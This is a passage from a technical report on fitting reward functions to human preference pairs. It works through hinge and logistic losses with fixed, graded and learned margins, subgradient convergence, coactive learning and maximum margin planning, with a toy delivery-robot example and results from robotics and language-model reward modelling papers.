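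Computing the features requires no knowledge of the task. A clustering algorithm groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into states, and a trajectory's features are the fractions of time it spends in each state. The weight on a state acts as a reward for being there, and the score is the average reward per time step instead of the total. The behaviour comes from a small neural network with 37 or 397 parameters. The score is computed from the features instead of these parameters because a tiny change in the parameters can produce completely different behaviour.

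Choosing the next behaviour is harder, because the current θ gives zero weight to any state that no trajectory has visited, so maximising the score would never reward exploration. For each candidate trajectory, Akrour and colleagues solve the quadratic program twice, once as if the expert preferred the candidate to the current best and once as if the expert preferred the current best. They use each solution to score the trajectory assumed to be preferred in that case. The candidate's value is the sum of the two scores, each divided by the minimum of its own quadratic program. A high minimum means that the assumed answer is hard to reconcile with earlier ones, so dividing by it is a rough substitute for weighting by the probability of that answer.

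They tested the loop on two simulated problems, averaging over 101 runs with C = 100:

| | Mountain car | Cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive an underpowered car to the top of a hill | Set the drug dose over 12 months |
| Preferred trajectory | Reaches the top sooner, or gets closer to it | Lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Optimal after 7 rounds on average | Optimal in the second round |
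| APRIL | Catches up after 15 rounds | Catches up after 15 rounds |

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, started with an expert's trajectory, while APRIL had only one yes-or-no answer per round. A general-purpose search method without a reward model or demonstrations did not catch up on either problem in the rounds allowed.

Fifteen answers is impressively few, but they were generated by a formula, without errors. Akrour and colleagues leave robustness to wrong answers for later work. They also point out that the comparisons are always few relative to the number of features, so many weight vectors fit them all. This matters less for APRIL than for a one-off fit, because APRIL is meant to find a good policy and each new comparison tests behaviour that is promising under the current model.

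### The subgradient method

A quadratic program with a few dozen pairs is quick to solve, but standard solvers struggle with large data sets. The running time of interior-point solvers typically grows with the cube of the number of examples, and their memory use grows with the square (Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and Srebro, *Pegasos*, 2007). For the largest training set mentioned earlier, which has 52,326 comparisons, a matrix with a row and a column for each comparison would have 2.7 billion entries.

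The alternative is to take small steps against the slope, as in the small example, using a subgradient at any corner. For a convex function f, Zamani and Glineur (2023), in *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods*, define a subgradient at x as any vector g for which

f(y) ≥ f(x) + gᵀ(y − x) for every y.

In other words, the flat sheet through the point x with slope g never rises above the graph. For the hinge loss with the penalty, one subgradient is λθ minus the sum of Δᵢ over all pairs with gaps below 1. The update with step size η is then

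θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ + η Σ Δᵢ, summing over the pairs with gaps below 1.

The loss can rise from one step to the next, which is why Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* (2014) notes that this is not strictly a descent method. What shrinks is the distance to the best weights θ*. Writing θ′ for the weights after the step,

‖θ′ − θ*‖² = ‖θ − θ*‖² − 2η gᵀ(θ − θ*) + η²‖g‖².

The definition of a subgradient implies that gᵀ(θ − θ*) is at least the excess loss, which is the current loss minus the lowest possible loss. A small enough step therefore always brings θ closer to θ*. Let R be the distance from the starting point to θ*, and let G be an upper limit on the length of any subgradient. Summing the equation over T steps shows that the average excess loss is at most R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2. The step size η = R/(G√T) makes this bound equal to RG/√T. Because the loss is convex, the average of the weight vectors from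 these steps also has an excess loss of at most RG/√T. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) gives the same bound.

For the unregularised delivery robot, R is at most 1 and G is √20, the length of (2, −4). The bound guarantees an excess loss below 0.1 only after 2,000 steps, but the search with steps of 0.25 reached zero in two. The bound holds even for the worst convex function with the same R and G, and Bubeck shows that no method that uses only losses and subgradients can improve on this rate in general. The bound depends on the number of features only through R and G.

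The step size η matters more here than for a smooth loss. *Discrete graphical models* (2020) explains that the slope of a smooth function fades near the minimum, so steps with a constant η get shorter. At a kink the slope stays large, and a constant η makes the search jump back and forth across the minimum. The delivery robot's best weights, (0, −1), lie on two such kinks. If there is a small penalty and the search has reached (0.25, −1.25), the penalty shrinks the weights until B over A drops below its margin, then the next step pushes them out again, and the cycle repeats.

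A shrinking step size avoids this. The main options are:

| Objective | Step size at step t | Excess loss after T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, T known in advance | R/(G√T) | at most RG/√T |
| Hinge loss, T unknown | R/(G√t) | of order RG/√T |
| Hinge loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖² | 2/(λ(t + 1)) | at most 2G²/(λ(T + 1)) |

Bubeck gives the second rate up to a logarithmic factor, and *Subgradient Gliding Method for Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2026) cites a proof of the rate without that factor. The last row comes from *Quantum Hamiltonian Descent for Non-smooth Optimization* (2025) and applies to the best weights found so far. Cutting the error tenfold may take 100 times as many steps with the hinge loss alone, but 10 times as many are enough with the penalty. This advantage is weaker when λ is smaller.

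In the last row, no single G covers all weights, because the penalty's slope λθ grows without limit as θ grows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use duality to show that the best weights have length at most 1/√λ, and they scale θ back to that length whenever a step takes it beyond. They average the hinge losses instead of summing them, so their λ corresponds to this report's λ divided by the number of pairs. *Convergence Rates for Deterministic and Stochastic Subgradient Methods Without Lipschitz Continuity* (2017) proves a 1/T rate without a global G for a class of functions that includes this one.

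Pegasos also works with one example or a small random sample per step, so the number of steps needed does not depend on the size of the data set. It solved a text classification problem with 800,000 training examples in under five seconds. A preference fit has the same form, with each Δᵢ as a training example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that solving the problem extremely precisely is usually a waste of effort, because the loss is only a proxy for accuracy on new examples.

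### Coactive learning: correcting a robot's own proposals

A person can also produce preference pairs by improving on what a robot proposes, an approach called coactive learning. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, developed it for a grocery checkout robot, which should keep a knife away from people and not lift eggs too high. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, added household tasks and a full proof.

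The robot samples several possible movements and proposes the one with the highest current score θᵀΦ. The user then picks a better one from a ranked list, or moves one point of the path, either by pushing the arm or in a simulator. The user's version only has to be somewhat better than the proposal, not the best possible. The update is

θ ← θ + Φ(user's version) − Φ(robot's proposal).

This is a subgradient step of size 1 on a single pair, with margin 0 and no penalty. If the user's version was among the sampled movements, it cannot score higher than the proposal, so every correction changes the weights.

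The guarantee is about regret, which is the average difference in the user's true score between the best trajectory and the one that the robot proposed. Assume that the true score is linear in the same features with weights θ*, that no feature vector is longer than B, and that each correction makes up at least a fraction α of the difference between the proposal and the best trajectory. After T corrections,

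average regret ≤ 2B‖θ*‖ / (α√T).

If some corrections fall short of the fraction α, the bound increases by their average shortfall divided by α.

The proof tracks the length of θ and its inner product with θ*. Each update adds a vector of length at most 2B. Because the gap before the update is not positive, the squared length of θ grows by at most 4B² each time, so after T updates θ is no longer than 2B√T. Each update also increases θᵀθ* by exactly the true improvement in that correction. This product cannot exceed the length of θ times the length of θ*, so the total true improvement is at most 2B√T‖θ*‖. Dividing by αT gives the bound. Halving the bound takes four times as many corrections. The bound concerns only the quality of the proposals, and different weights can lead to equally good proposals, so it does not establish that the learned score converges to the user's hidden score, although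 Jain and colleagues describe it as doing so.

They tested the method on 16 checkout tasks with a Baxter robot and 35 household tasks with a PR2. Experts had rated 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5, and the test measured how good the robot's top choice was relative to the best available, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaged over 20 rounds of feedback with no earlier training, the results were:

| Method | Checkout tasks | Household tasks |
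|---|---|---|
| Path planner that ignores preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hand-coded preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Maximum margin planning, treating each correction as optimal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Treating every correction as the best possible trajectory hurt performance, because later corrections then contradicted earlier ones. In a small user study, five people trained the Baxter on ten tasks each. On average, each task took 5.5 minutes, with about three selections from a list and two physical corrections. Each person also rated their own trajectories and those trained by the others. The two ratings differed by 0.6 points on average, and two of the five people rated the others' trajectories higher. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences differed only slightly between people.

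### Keeping the whole set of rewards

Since the comparisons may leave many rewards in play, another approach is to keep all of them. Each requirement θᵀΔ ≥ m allows the weights on one side of a flat boundary, so all the requirements together leave a region with flat sides, such as the delivery robot's wedge. Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, describe such a region for rewards with a separate entry between −1 and 1 for every state and action. They keep every reward for which

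z ≥ −ε for every pair,

where ε is a tolerance that the designer sets. With ε at zero or above, the region always contains the all-zero reward. A strictly positive required gap excludes it, just as the margin does in the hinge loss. Demonstrations by an expert add further linear constraints, and linear programming can then find, for example, the reward that most separates the expert from an agent that acts at random.

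Kim and colleagues also bound the chance that a new pair breaks the constraint. With probability at least 1 − δ, this chance is at most √(log(1/δ)/(2N)), where N is the number of comparisons in the data. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 this is 3.9%. The bound seems too optimistic for a reward chosen after seeing the data, because it contains no term for the number of states and actions. A reward table with far more entries than comparisons can satisfy all of them by accident and still do no better than chance on new ones. The bound also holds for the all-zero reward whenever ε is positive, so it does not show that a reward is useful.

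In their experiments, with ten states and two actions, the linear program needed fewer comparisons than a method that assumes Bradley–Terry choices. But the simulated evaluator always chose the trajectory with the higher return, which favours a method that treats every answer as a hard constraint.

New questions can shrink the region. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, choose each question so that its boundary passes through a central point of the remaining region, which means that any answer removes a substantial part of it. One such point is the analytic centre, which maximises the product of its distances to all the boundaries. With n weights, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where R is now the size of the starting region and ε is the required precision. Only the direction of θ matters, since rescaling the reward changes no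 preference.

For the delivery robot, the three original preferences leave a 72° range of directions. Asking whether one more collision is worth about six more units of progress would cut that range in half. The answer would also rule out one of the rewards that the two step sizes produced, because the trade is worthwhile under (0.25, −1.25) but not under (0.1, −1.1). Ten such questions, each halving the range, would narrow it to less than a tenth of a degree.

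The trajectories in these questions are hypothetical. Shi and Knox construct pairs with the feature totals they need instead of searching a fixed data set, and they admit that people may struggle to judge unfamiliar cases. By default, they also orient the features so that more is always better and allow only non-negative weights. For the delivery robot, this would rule out the weights (−0.1, −1.3) regardless of how people answered.

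They have not yet tested the method in experiments, and its main strength could become a weakness with real people. Every question divides the remaining region, so either answer is consistent with all the earlier ones and the constraints never conflict. A mistaken answer therefore goes undetected and permanently removes the correct weights, so all later questions narrow down the wrong part of the region.

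## Choosing the margins: fixed or dependent on the gap

The fits in the previous section used a margin of 1 for every pair. For a linear reward, replacing the 1 with another number has the same effect as changing the regularisation. Varying the margin between pairs has a larger effect because it adds information about how strongly people prefer one trajectory to another.

### Why a fixed margin is not a separate setting

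With the same margin m for every pair, the regularised loss is

(λ/2)‖θ‖² + Σᵢ max(0, m − θᵀΔᵢ).

Write θ = mθ′, so that θ′ is the same reward measured in units of m. Every hinge term then contains a factor m and the penalty contains a factor m², so the total is

m × [(λm/2)‖θ′‖² + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − θ′ᵀΔᵢ)].

The factor m in front does not affect which θ′ is best, and the bracket is the loss with margin 1 and regularisation λm. A fit with margin m and regularisation λ therefore gives m times the weights of a fit with margin 1 and regularisation λm. For the delivery robot, margin 1 with λ = 2 gave (0.1, −0.8), so margin 2 with λ = 1 gives (0.2, −1.6). The two rewards rank all trajectories in the same order. Tuning m as well as λ produces no new rankings, so a designer may as well keep m = 1 and tune only λ.

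This equivalence depends on the shape of the hinge. The same substitution in a logistic loss with a margin, log(1 + exp(m − z)), produces m × (1/m) log(1 + exp(m(1 − z′))), where z′ is the gap under θ′. This is m times a logistic loss with margin 1 and sharpness m, so a larger margin also makes the curve more like a hinge. The equivalence also fails when something else fixes the unit of the score, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where the score was a log-ratio of probabilities.

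### Margins that follow the strength of a preference

Each pair can instead have its own margin mᵢ, larger for stronger preferences. The same substitution shows that multiplying all the margins by a constant c is equivalent to multiplying λ by c. If the designer tunes λ, only the relative sizes of the margins matter, so margins of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice of rewards as 10, 20 and 30.

Suppose the person who judged the delivery robot's trips slightly prefers B to A, clearly prefers A to C and strongly prefers B to C. With margins of 1, 2 and 3, the requirements are

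−θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 1,  2θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 2,  θ₁ − 2θ₂ ≥ 3.

The third requirement is again the sum of the first two. With a small penalty, the quadratic program gives the shortest vector that satisfies all three, θ = (1/3, −4/3), which meets each margin exactly. The weight on progress is now positive, whereas with equal margins it was zero.

The extra information comes from comparing the two smaller gaps. B had one collision fewer than A, and A had one fewer than C. If only collisions mattered, the two preferences would be equally strong. A also made two more units of progress than C, while B made one unit less than A, so a positive weight on progress explains why A over C is the stronger preference. Exchanging the two strengths reverses the conclusion:

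| Margins for B over A, A over C, B over C | Weights θ | Change in return for 8 more progress and 1 more collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (1/3, −4/3) | +1.33 |
| 2, 1, 3 | (−1/3, −5/3) | −4.33 |

All three rewards put the trips in the order B, A, C. The person's choices are identical in the three rows, so whether to risk a collision for more progress depends only on the penalty and on how the person graded the strengths of those choices.

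The penalty still affects which weights are chosen, because a margin is only a lower limit on the gap. The weights (−0.1, −2.2) also meet margins of 1, 2 and 3, with gaps of 2.3, 2.0 and 4.3, although they give progress a negative weight. They make the gap for B over A larger than the gap for the pair with a margin of 2, contrary to the grades, but the hinge loss is zero because both gaps meet their margins.

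### Enlarging the margin or weighting the loss

Another way to use the strength of a preference is to keep the margin at 1 and multiply the pair's loss by a weight wᵢ. Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables* (2005) for predictions such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, where some mistakes are much worse than others. They called enlarging the margin "margin re-scaling" and weighting the loss "slack re-scaling". Either way, a misordered pair's loss is at least its strength, so the total loss is an upper bound on the combined strength of the misordered pairs.

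The two losses behave differently on pairs that are already in the right order. For a preference of strength 3:

| Gap z | Loss with margin 3 | Slope | Loss with margin 1 and weight 3 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | −1 | 6 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 1.5 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A larger margin raises the target for a pair, while a larger weight keeps the target the same but makes other pairs fall short first when the fit cannot meet every target. For the delivery robot with margins of 1, weights of 1, 2 and 3 on the three pairs don't change the solution, so they don't recover the information about progress in the data. With a small penalty, the solution is still (0, −1), which meets every margin, so there are no shortfalls to weight. With λ = 2, it is still (0.1, −0.8), because the only pair that falls short is B over A, which has a weight of 1.

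Tsochantaridis and colleagues nevertheless preferred weighting in some respects. Multiplying all the weights by a constant and dividing C by the same constant doesn't change the solution, whereas multiplying the margins does. For a linear reward this is a minor problem, since a matching change in λ means the reward is only rescaled. Their other objection is more serious. A large margin continues to penalize alternatives that are nowhere near being confused with the right answer. In the table, the pair with a gap of 2 is safely in order, but with a margin of 3 it still affects the parameters as strongly as a misordered pair.

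Choi and Stratos make a similar objection for neural models in *Handling Large Structural Costs in Neural Networks with Slack Rescaling*. An ideal objective would not penalize a correct answer, and they argue that enlarged margins depart from this when mistakes are rated as very serious. Weighting is therefore safer when strength means how important it is to get a pair right, while enlarging the margin suits strengths that describe differences in reward.

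### Which margins keep the problem convex

A margin can also depend on the reward function during the fit. For a linear reward, the loss max(0, m(θ) − θᵀΔ) is convex if m(θ) is convex in the weights, because subtracting a linear function from a convex function leaves it convex, and the maximum of two convex functions is convex. In the table, zᵢ is the model's gap on the given pair, and zⱼ is its gap on another pair, which people judged to be the weaker preference.

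| Margin | Loss | Convex in θ? |
|---|---|---|
| Number supplied with the data | max(0, mᵢ − zᵢ) | Yes |
| Model's gap on the weaker pair | max(0, zⱼ − zᵢ) | Yes, but the all-zero reward has no loss |
| The same gap plus a constant c > 0 | max(0, c + zⱼ − zᵢ) | Yes |
| Model's gap, capped at M | max(0, min(M, zⱼ) − zᵢ) | Not in general |
| Model's gap, held constant during each step | changes at every step | No single function to be convex |

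Margins count as supplied numbers when they come from human ratings or when a separate, finished reward model calculates them before the fit begins, but not when they come from the model being fitted. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024), for example, avoids the cost of human ratings by adjusting the margin during training according to the reward model's own confidence.

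Using the model's gap on the weaker pair as the margin gives a hinge loss with margin 0 on the difference between the two gaps. The all-zero reward therefore has zero loss, as it did for ordinary pairs with m = 0. Adding a constant c to the margin rules this out. Suppose the person only reports that A over C is a stronger preference than B over A. Subtracting the weaker pair's feature difference from the stronger pair's gives (2, −1) − (−1, −1) = (3, 0), so with c = 1 the loss is max(0, 1 − 3θ₁), which is zero only if θ₁ is at least 1/3. This one comparison between preferences determines the sign of the progress weight, which the penalty determined when the margins were 1, 2 and 3.

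This term cannot replace the ordinary hinge terms. On its own, with a small penalty, it gives the weights (1/3, 0), which produce the larger difference between the gaps by ranking A above B. Adding the three original requirements with margins of 1 gives (1/3, −4/3), the same weights as the graded margins.

Capping a margin is a natural way to stop it from growing too large, but a cap can create a second valley. Take one weight θ, a gap of 0.5θ for the stronger pair and a gap of θ for the weaker one, capped at 1. The loss is

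max(0, min(1, θ) − 0.5θ),

which is 0 at θ = 0, 0.5 at θ = 1 and 0 again at θ = 2. The line between the two zeros runs below the hump, so the loss is not convex. A floor does no such harm. Replacing zⱼ with max(0, zⱼ), so that the margin is never negative, keeps the loss convex.

The last row of the table describes a "stop-gradient", in which the program calculates the margin from the current reward function but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. Each step is a correct subgradient step for a convex loss, but that loss changes from one step to the next, and in general no fixed loss could produce the same steps.

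The delivery robot example shows why. Suppose A over C is the stronger preference and B over A is the weaker, with c = 0. When θ₁ < 0, the margin exceeds the gap and the step adds η(2, −1), the feature difference for A over C alone. When θ₁ > 0, there is no step. A fixed loss with these slopes would have to rise with θ₂ just left of the line θ₁ = 0 and stay constant just right of it, which no continuous function can do. The guarantee that small subgradient steps approach the best weights therefore doesn't apply, even though the reward is linear.

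### Maximum margin planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) taught a mobile robot which terrain to avoid, using margins that grow with the difference between two trajectories. Engineers usually set the cost (negative reward) of crossing each type of ground by hand, then watch the robot and adjust. In Ratliff et al.'s method, a teacher shows a good path across a map, and the program finds costs under which a planner would choose that path.

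A demonstration supplies far more than one preference pair, because the demonstrated path τ* should beat every other path τ in the same problem. The requirement is

R_θ(τ*) ≥ R_θ(τ) + L(τ) for every path τ.

The margin L(τ) measures how far τ departs from the demonstration τ*, for instance by counting the map cells that τ visits and the teacher did not. A path that strays by one cell needs to score only 1 point less than the demonstration, while a path through a completely different area needs to score much less. The margin of τ* is zero. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing the count so that paths close to the demonstration had smaller margins.

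There are far too many paths to list, so they penalised only the largest violation:

max over all τ of [R_θ(τ) + L(τ)] − R_θ(τ*).

For a linear reward, every expression in the square brackets is affine in θ, and a maximum of affine functions is convex. Because R_θ and L are both sums over steps, a standard planner can find this maximum once each cell's share of L is added to the cell's reward. This addition makes straying from the demonstrated path more attractive, so if the planner still chooses the demonstrated path, that path is best by the required margin.

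Otherwise, the planner returns some other path τ̂, and the update is

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ + η[Φ(τ*) − Φ(τ̂)].

Suppose trip B is a demonstration for the delivery robot, and the only alternatives are A and C, with margins 1 and 3. With θ = (1, −1), the returns of A, B and C are 2, 2 and −1. Adding the margins gives 3, 2 and 2, so the planner picks A and the loss is 1. The update adds η(−1, −1) to the weights, before any shrinkage from the penalty.

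Weighting the loss would work much less well here. The program would have to maximise L(τ) × (1 − R_θ(τ*) + R_θ(τ)), which contains the product of two sums over steps. That product does not split into a separate amount for each cell, so a standard planner cannot maximise the expression.

The experiments used a squared version of the loss, which is still convex because the violation is never negative. One test used features from the colours of a satellite image. When the training example was a single path along a road, the learned costs kept the planner on roads in a different region. When it was a path through trees, they kept the planner under cover. In another test, which used laser measurements from a helicopter, the learned paths avoided buildings and grass in favour of roads.

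Two alternatives did worse on the laser data. A classifier that predicted the teacher's next move was right 70 to 85% of the time, but its errors accumulated and produced poor paths. Costs fitted to regions that a trainer had labelled as low, medium or high cost looked sensible on the map but led to significantly worse plans. Most of the evidence consists of example paths, which show that the method can work but not how reliably.

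A theoretical argument also supports the growing margin. If some weights meet every margin and the features are bounded, the total departure from the teacher over n successive planning problems grows no faster than √(n(1 + ln n)), up to a constant factor. Ratliff and colleagues note that with the same margin for every wrong path, their bound would be much weaker and would depend on the size of the map.

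Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, directly compared the three kinds of margin on a related task, reading handwritten words letter by letter. They trained one model with no margin, one with a fixed margin of 1 and one whose margin grew with the difference between the two readings. Each of the ten rounds used 600 training examples and 5,500 test examples. The model with the growing margin generalised noticeably better than the other two, the one with the fixed margin came second, and the one with no margin quickly overfitted.

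Maximum margin planning assumes that the demonstration is better than every other trajectory. This assumption is a weakness for preference data, and it is why the method did poorly on the imperfect corrections in Jain and colleagues' robot experiments.

### Ratings as margins: Llama 2 and its successor

For preference pairs, the most obvious source of margins is a person's rating of how much better one item is. Meta used such ratings for the chatbot in *Llama 2* (2023), training its reward models on about 1.4 million comparisons of its own along with public data. Annotators chose the better of two answers and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The rating determined a margin inside a logistic loss,

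log(1 + exp(m − z)).

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the margins Meta tried included 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four ratings.

Adding a margin m to a logistic loss shifts the curve, but the slope never reaches zero, so every pair continues to affect the fit. When the gap z equals m, the slope is still −½. The loss therefore pushes apart a pair with a margin of 3 and a gap of 3 about ten times as strongly as it would without the margin.

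*Llama 2* reports that the margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs of clearly different answers. These were also the easiest pairs; the final helpfulness model was right on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in its own test set, versus 54.7% of the "negligibly better or unsure" ones. Meta considered accuracy on the clear cases the most important for training the chatbot. The margin also tended to split the reward scores into two clusters, and more so when it was larger.

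Meta kept the same training objective for Llama 3 but dropped the margin, because its benefit diminished as the amount of data grew (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). A large data set may already show how strong preferences are through how often people disagree about similar answers. According to Lambert, using the strength of a preference has improved some models.

When people score each answer separately, the margin can be the difference between the two scores. In Lambert's example, ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. *UltraFeedback* (2023) calculated margins this way for a reward model with 13 billion parameters, again with a logistic loss. The model's training data came from several sources with different scoring scales, so a difference of 3 did not always mean the same thing. Because this mismatch could make training unstable, *UltraFeedback* rescaled the margins to between 0 and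 1. It used a margin of 0 for data that recorded only which answer won.

### Comparing preferences with each other

People often compare more consistently than they score, so *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking them which of two preferences is stronger. The two preferences can concern different questions to the chatbot. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the gap between A and B should be larger than the gap between C and D, whatever the units.

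Their loss is logistic, with the model's gap on the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger one. They applied a stop-gradient to this margin because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference, as the weights (1/3, 0) did for the delivery robot. Training was still unstable because the margins could grow without limit, so they clipped the margins between 0 and a chosen maximum and computed them with a slowly updated copy of the model. The method loses any guarantee of convexity, but it was designed for neural language models, which lack that guarantee anyway.

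The experiments tested the idea with direct preference optimisation. The main one trained a model with 3 billion parameters on *UltraFeedback* data and used the differences between the dataset's recorded scores to determine which preference was stronger. Preferences were paired either randomly, which puts strong preferences on the stronger side more often, or in a balanced way, which compares every preference with two weaker ones. The win rate is against a model trained without a margin, as judged by a larger reward model.

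| Training method | Accuracy on test pairs | Rank correlation with true score gaps | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2% | 0.30 | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 0.30 | 54.9% |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 0.35 | 61.3% |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 0.35 | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, balanced pairing | 80.0% | 0.37 | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random pairing | 71.1% | 0.37 | 62.4% |

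Margins that varied with preference strength clearly produced better answers than a fixed margin. The difference between random pairing and the true score differences is within the reported uncertainty, a good result for a method that uses no scores. Balanced pairing predicted far more choices correctly but produced worse answers. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it fitted weak, noisy preferences at the expense of strong ones.

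In a more realistic test, a language model directly judged which of 5,000 preferences from the same data were stronger. Random pairing won 62.2% of comparisons and the score differences won 56.9%, but all the methods performed about equally well on a standard test of how well models pick the better answer. Random pairing also repeats strong preferences more often, which gives them more weight, so its advantage may not come from the margin alone. Language models judged the strength of preferences in both experiments, so neither tested the claim that people find such comparisons easy.

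### Learning what each rating means

Setting the margins for "slightly better" and "significantly better" by hand is largely guesswork. Afsharrad and colleagues instead divide the possible gaps into intervals, one for each rating, and learn the boundaries from the data. For instance, a gap between the first and second positive boundaries corresponds to "slightly better", while a gap close to zero in either direction means the two answers are about equal.

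Matching each rating to an interval of reward gaps sets an upper limit as well as a lower one, so the fit penalises a gap that is too large for the rating. A margin of 1 for "slightly better" would accept a gap of 10. Intervals also answer one criticism of margins in a logistic loss, which is that the margins don't come from any model of how people rate. With a margin of 3 and two equally good answers, the expression that would normally be the probability of an answer winning is about 5% for each, so the two add up to about 10% instead of 100%.

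Afsharrad and colleagues derive two losses. The likelihood loss assumes that the probability of a rating is

σ(upper threshold − z) − σ(lower threshold − z),

where σ is the sigmoid, and takes the negative logarithm. The all-threshold loss adds a logistic penalty for every threshold, which is large when the gap lies on the wrong side of it. A rating that is off by several levels crosses several thresholds and so has a larger loss.

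The loss can remain convex when the thresholds are learned. For a linear reward, each term of the all-threshold loss depends on the difference between a threshold ζ and θᵀΔ, which is linear in ζ and θ together. The loss is therefore jointly convex in ζ and θ, as it would be with hinge penalties. Keeping the thresholds in order adds only linear constraints. Afsharrad and colleagues instead enforce the order by writing each step between thresholds as an exponential, which is convenient for training neural networks but loses joint convexity.

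The logistic losses also have no finite best solution if the reward function and thresholds put every training pair in the correct interval, because multiplying both by a number above 1 always lowers the loss. These losses are therefore paired with a penalty on the size of the thresholds. A hinge penalty with a fixed margin around each threshold would reach zero at a finite scale.

Three language models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, were trained as reward models on two data sets with seven rating levels. The table averages their results over the six combinations of model and data set for two benchmarks of reward-model accuracy. With "soft labels", a stronger rating gives the preferred answer a higher target probability.

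| How the fit uses the rating | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in a logistic loss | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weight on a logistic loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned thresholds, likelihood loss | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Learned thresholds, all-threshold loss | 75.3% | 60.7% |

The likelihood loss had the best average on both benchmarks, although it came first in only seven of the twelve comparisons. Its thresholds were symmetric, so the boundary for "A is slightly better" mirrored the one for "B is slightly better". A version that learned the two sides separately usually did worse. Neither margins nor weights consistently outperformed the other.

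Learned thresholds have a clearer advantage at predicting the ratings themselves. On 448 held-out pairs, a reward model trained with the likelihood loss predicted within one level of the human rating 72.5% of the time. The figure was 48.7% for a reward model trained with hand-set margins, with thresholds fitted afterwards.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average gap on misordered pairs was 87% smaller than with the ordinary logistic loss. That figure is hard to interpret because the penalty on the thresholds may have shrunk all the rewards. Dividing each model's gaps by their typical size would make the comparison fair.

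### When the gap itself is known

Sometimes the data include a measurement of how much better one trajectory is, such as a difference in lap times or in scores from a reliable evaluator. The fit can then treat the known gap g as a target instead of a lower limit, with the squared loss (z − g)². If the delivery robot's three gaps are known to be 1, 2 and 3, this loss is zero only at (1/3, −4/3), so no penalty is needed to select a reward. The hinge loss, by contrast, is zero throughout a wedge of weights, including some that penalize progress.

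The squared loss, however, makes the stronger assumption that a gap of 3 really is three times a gap of 1, so it is unsuitable if the numbers are only labels for "slightly", "clearly" and "strongly". A compromise is to ignore errors up to a tolerance ε and penalise any excess linearly, with the loss max(0, |z − g| − ε). This loss has one hinge for gaps that are too small and another for gaps that are too large, and it is convex for a linear reward.

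Ratliff and colleagues use the same idea to fit the known value v of the best path in a planning problem. Requiring the highest score of any path to be at most v + ε is a convex constraint, but requiring it to be at least v − ε is not. They therefore apply the lower limit to the score of the path given as best in the data. That score is linear in the weights, so the constraint is convex. The highest score of any path is at least as large, so it also meets the lower limit.

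If every item has a numerical score, a reward model can be fitted to the scores themselves or to the differences between pairs of scores. *Pointwise or Pairwise* analyses when it is better to predict differences. It assumes that a score is the sum of a part that the reward model can represent and a shift that affects every answer to the same question equally. For example, a person might score every delivery on a rainy day two points lower. A model that predicts single scores has to account for this shift, even though it is irrelevant to which of that day's deliveries was better. A model that predicts differences does not, because the shift cancels when one delivery's score is subtracted from another's on the same day.

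All the information in the score differences is already in the scores. Minimising the squared error over all pairs for a question is equivalent to subtracting that question's average error from each error before squaring, so a program does not need to go through the pairs. In effect, each question gets its own constant in the fit.

Using differences removes the bias from the shift but can make the estimate more variable. For example, if there is no shift and almost all the answers to each question are equally good, the differences are nearly all zero, while single scores still show how good answers to one question are compared with answers to another. For linear rewards, *Pointwise or Pairwise* proves error bounds for both methods and finds that neither is always better.

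A simulation with 200 situations and eight scored actions in each showed this trade-off. With no shift, predicting scores led to better choices than predicting differences in all eight repetitions of every tested setting where the data included some actions of differing value. When such actions made up only 2% of the samples, predicting differences led to better choices once the shift was large enough.

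The paper also fitted linear rewards to fixed features of chatbot answers, which is the convex case from the previous section. It used 800 questions for training and 200 for testing, with scores from three existing reward models. Regret was the score lost by picking the answer with the highest fitted reward. With at least 64 scored answers per question, predicting differences gave significantly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

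These results concern squared losses, and the paper leaves open whether the same trade-off applies to logistic losses. They do suggest that, when scores are available, trajectories should be paired within the same task and scored by the same person under the same conditions, so that any shift common to both scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the trajectories came from different tasks, the gap would also include the difference between the tasks' shifts.

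## Training a neural reward: where convexity is lost

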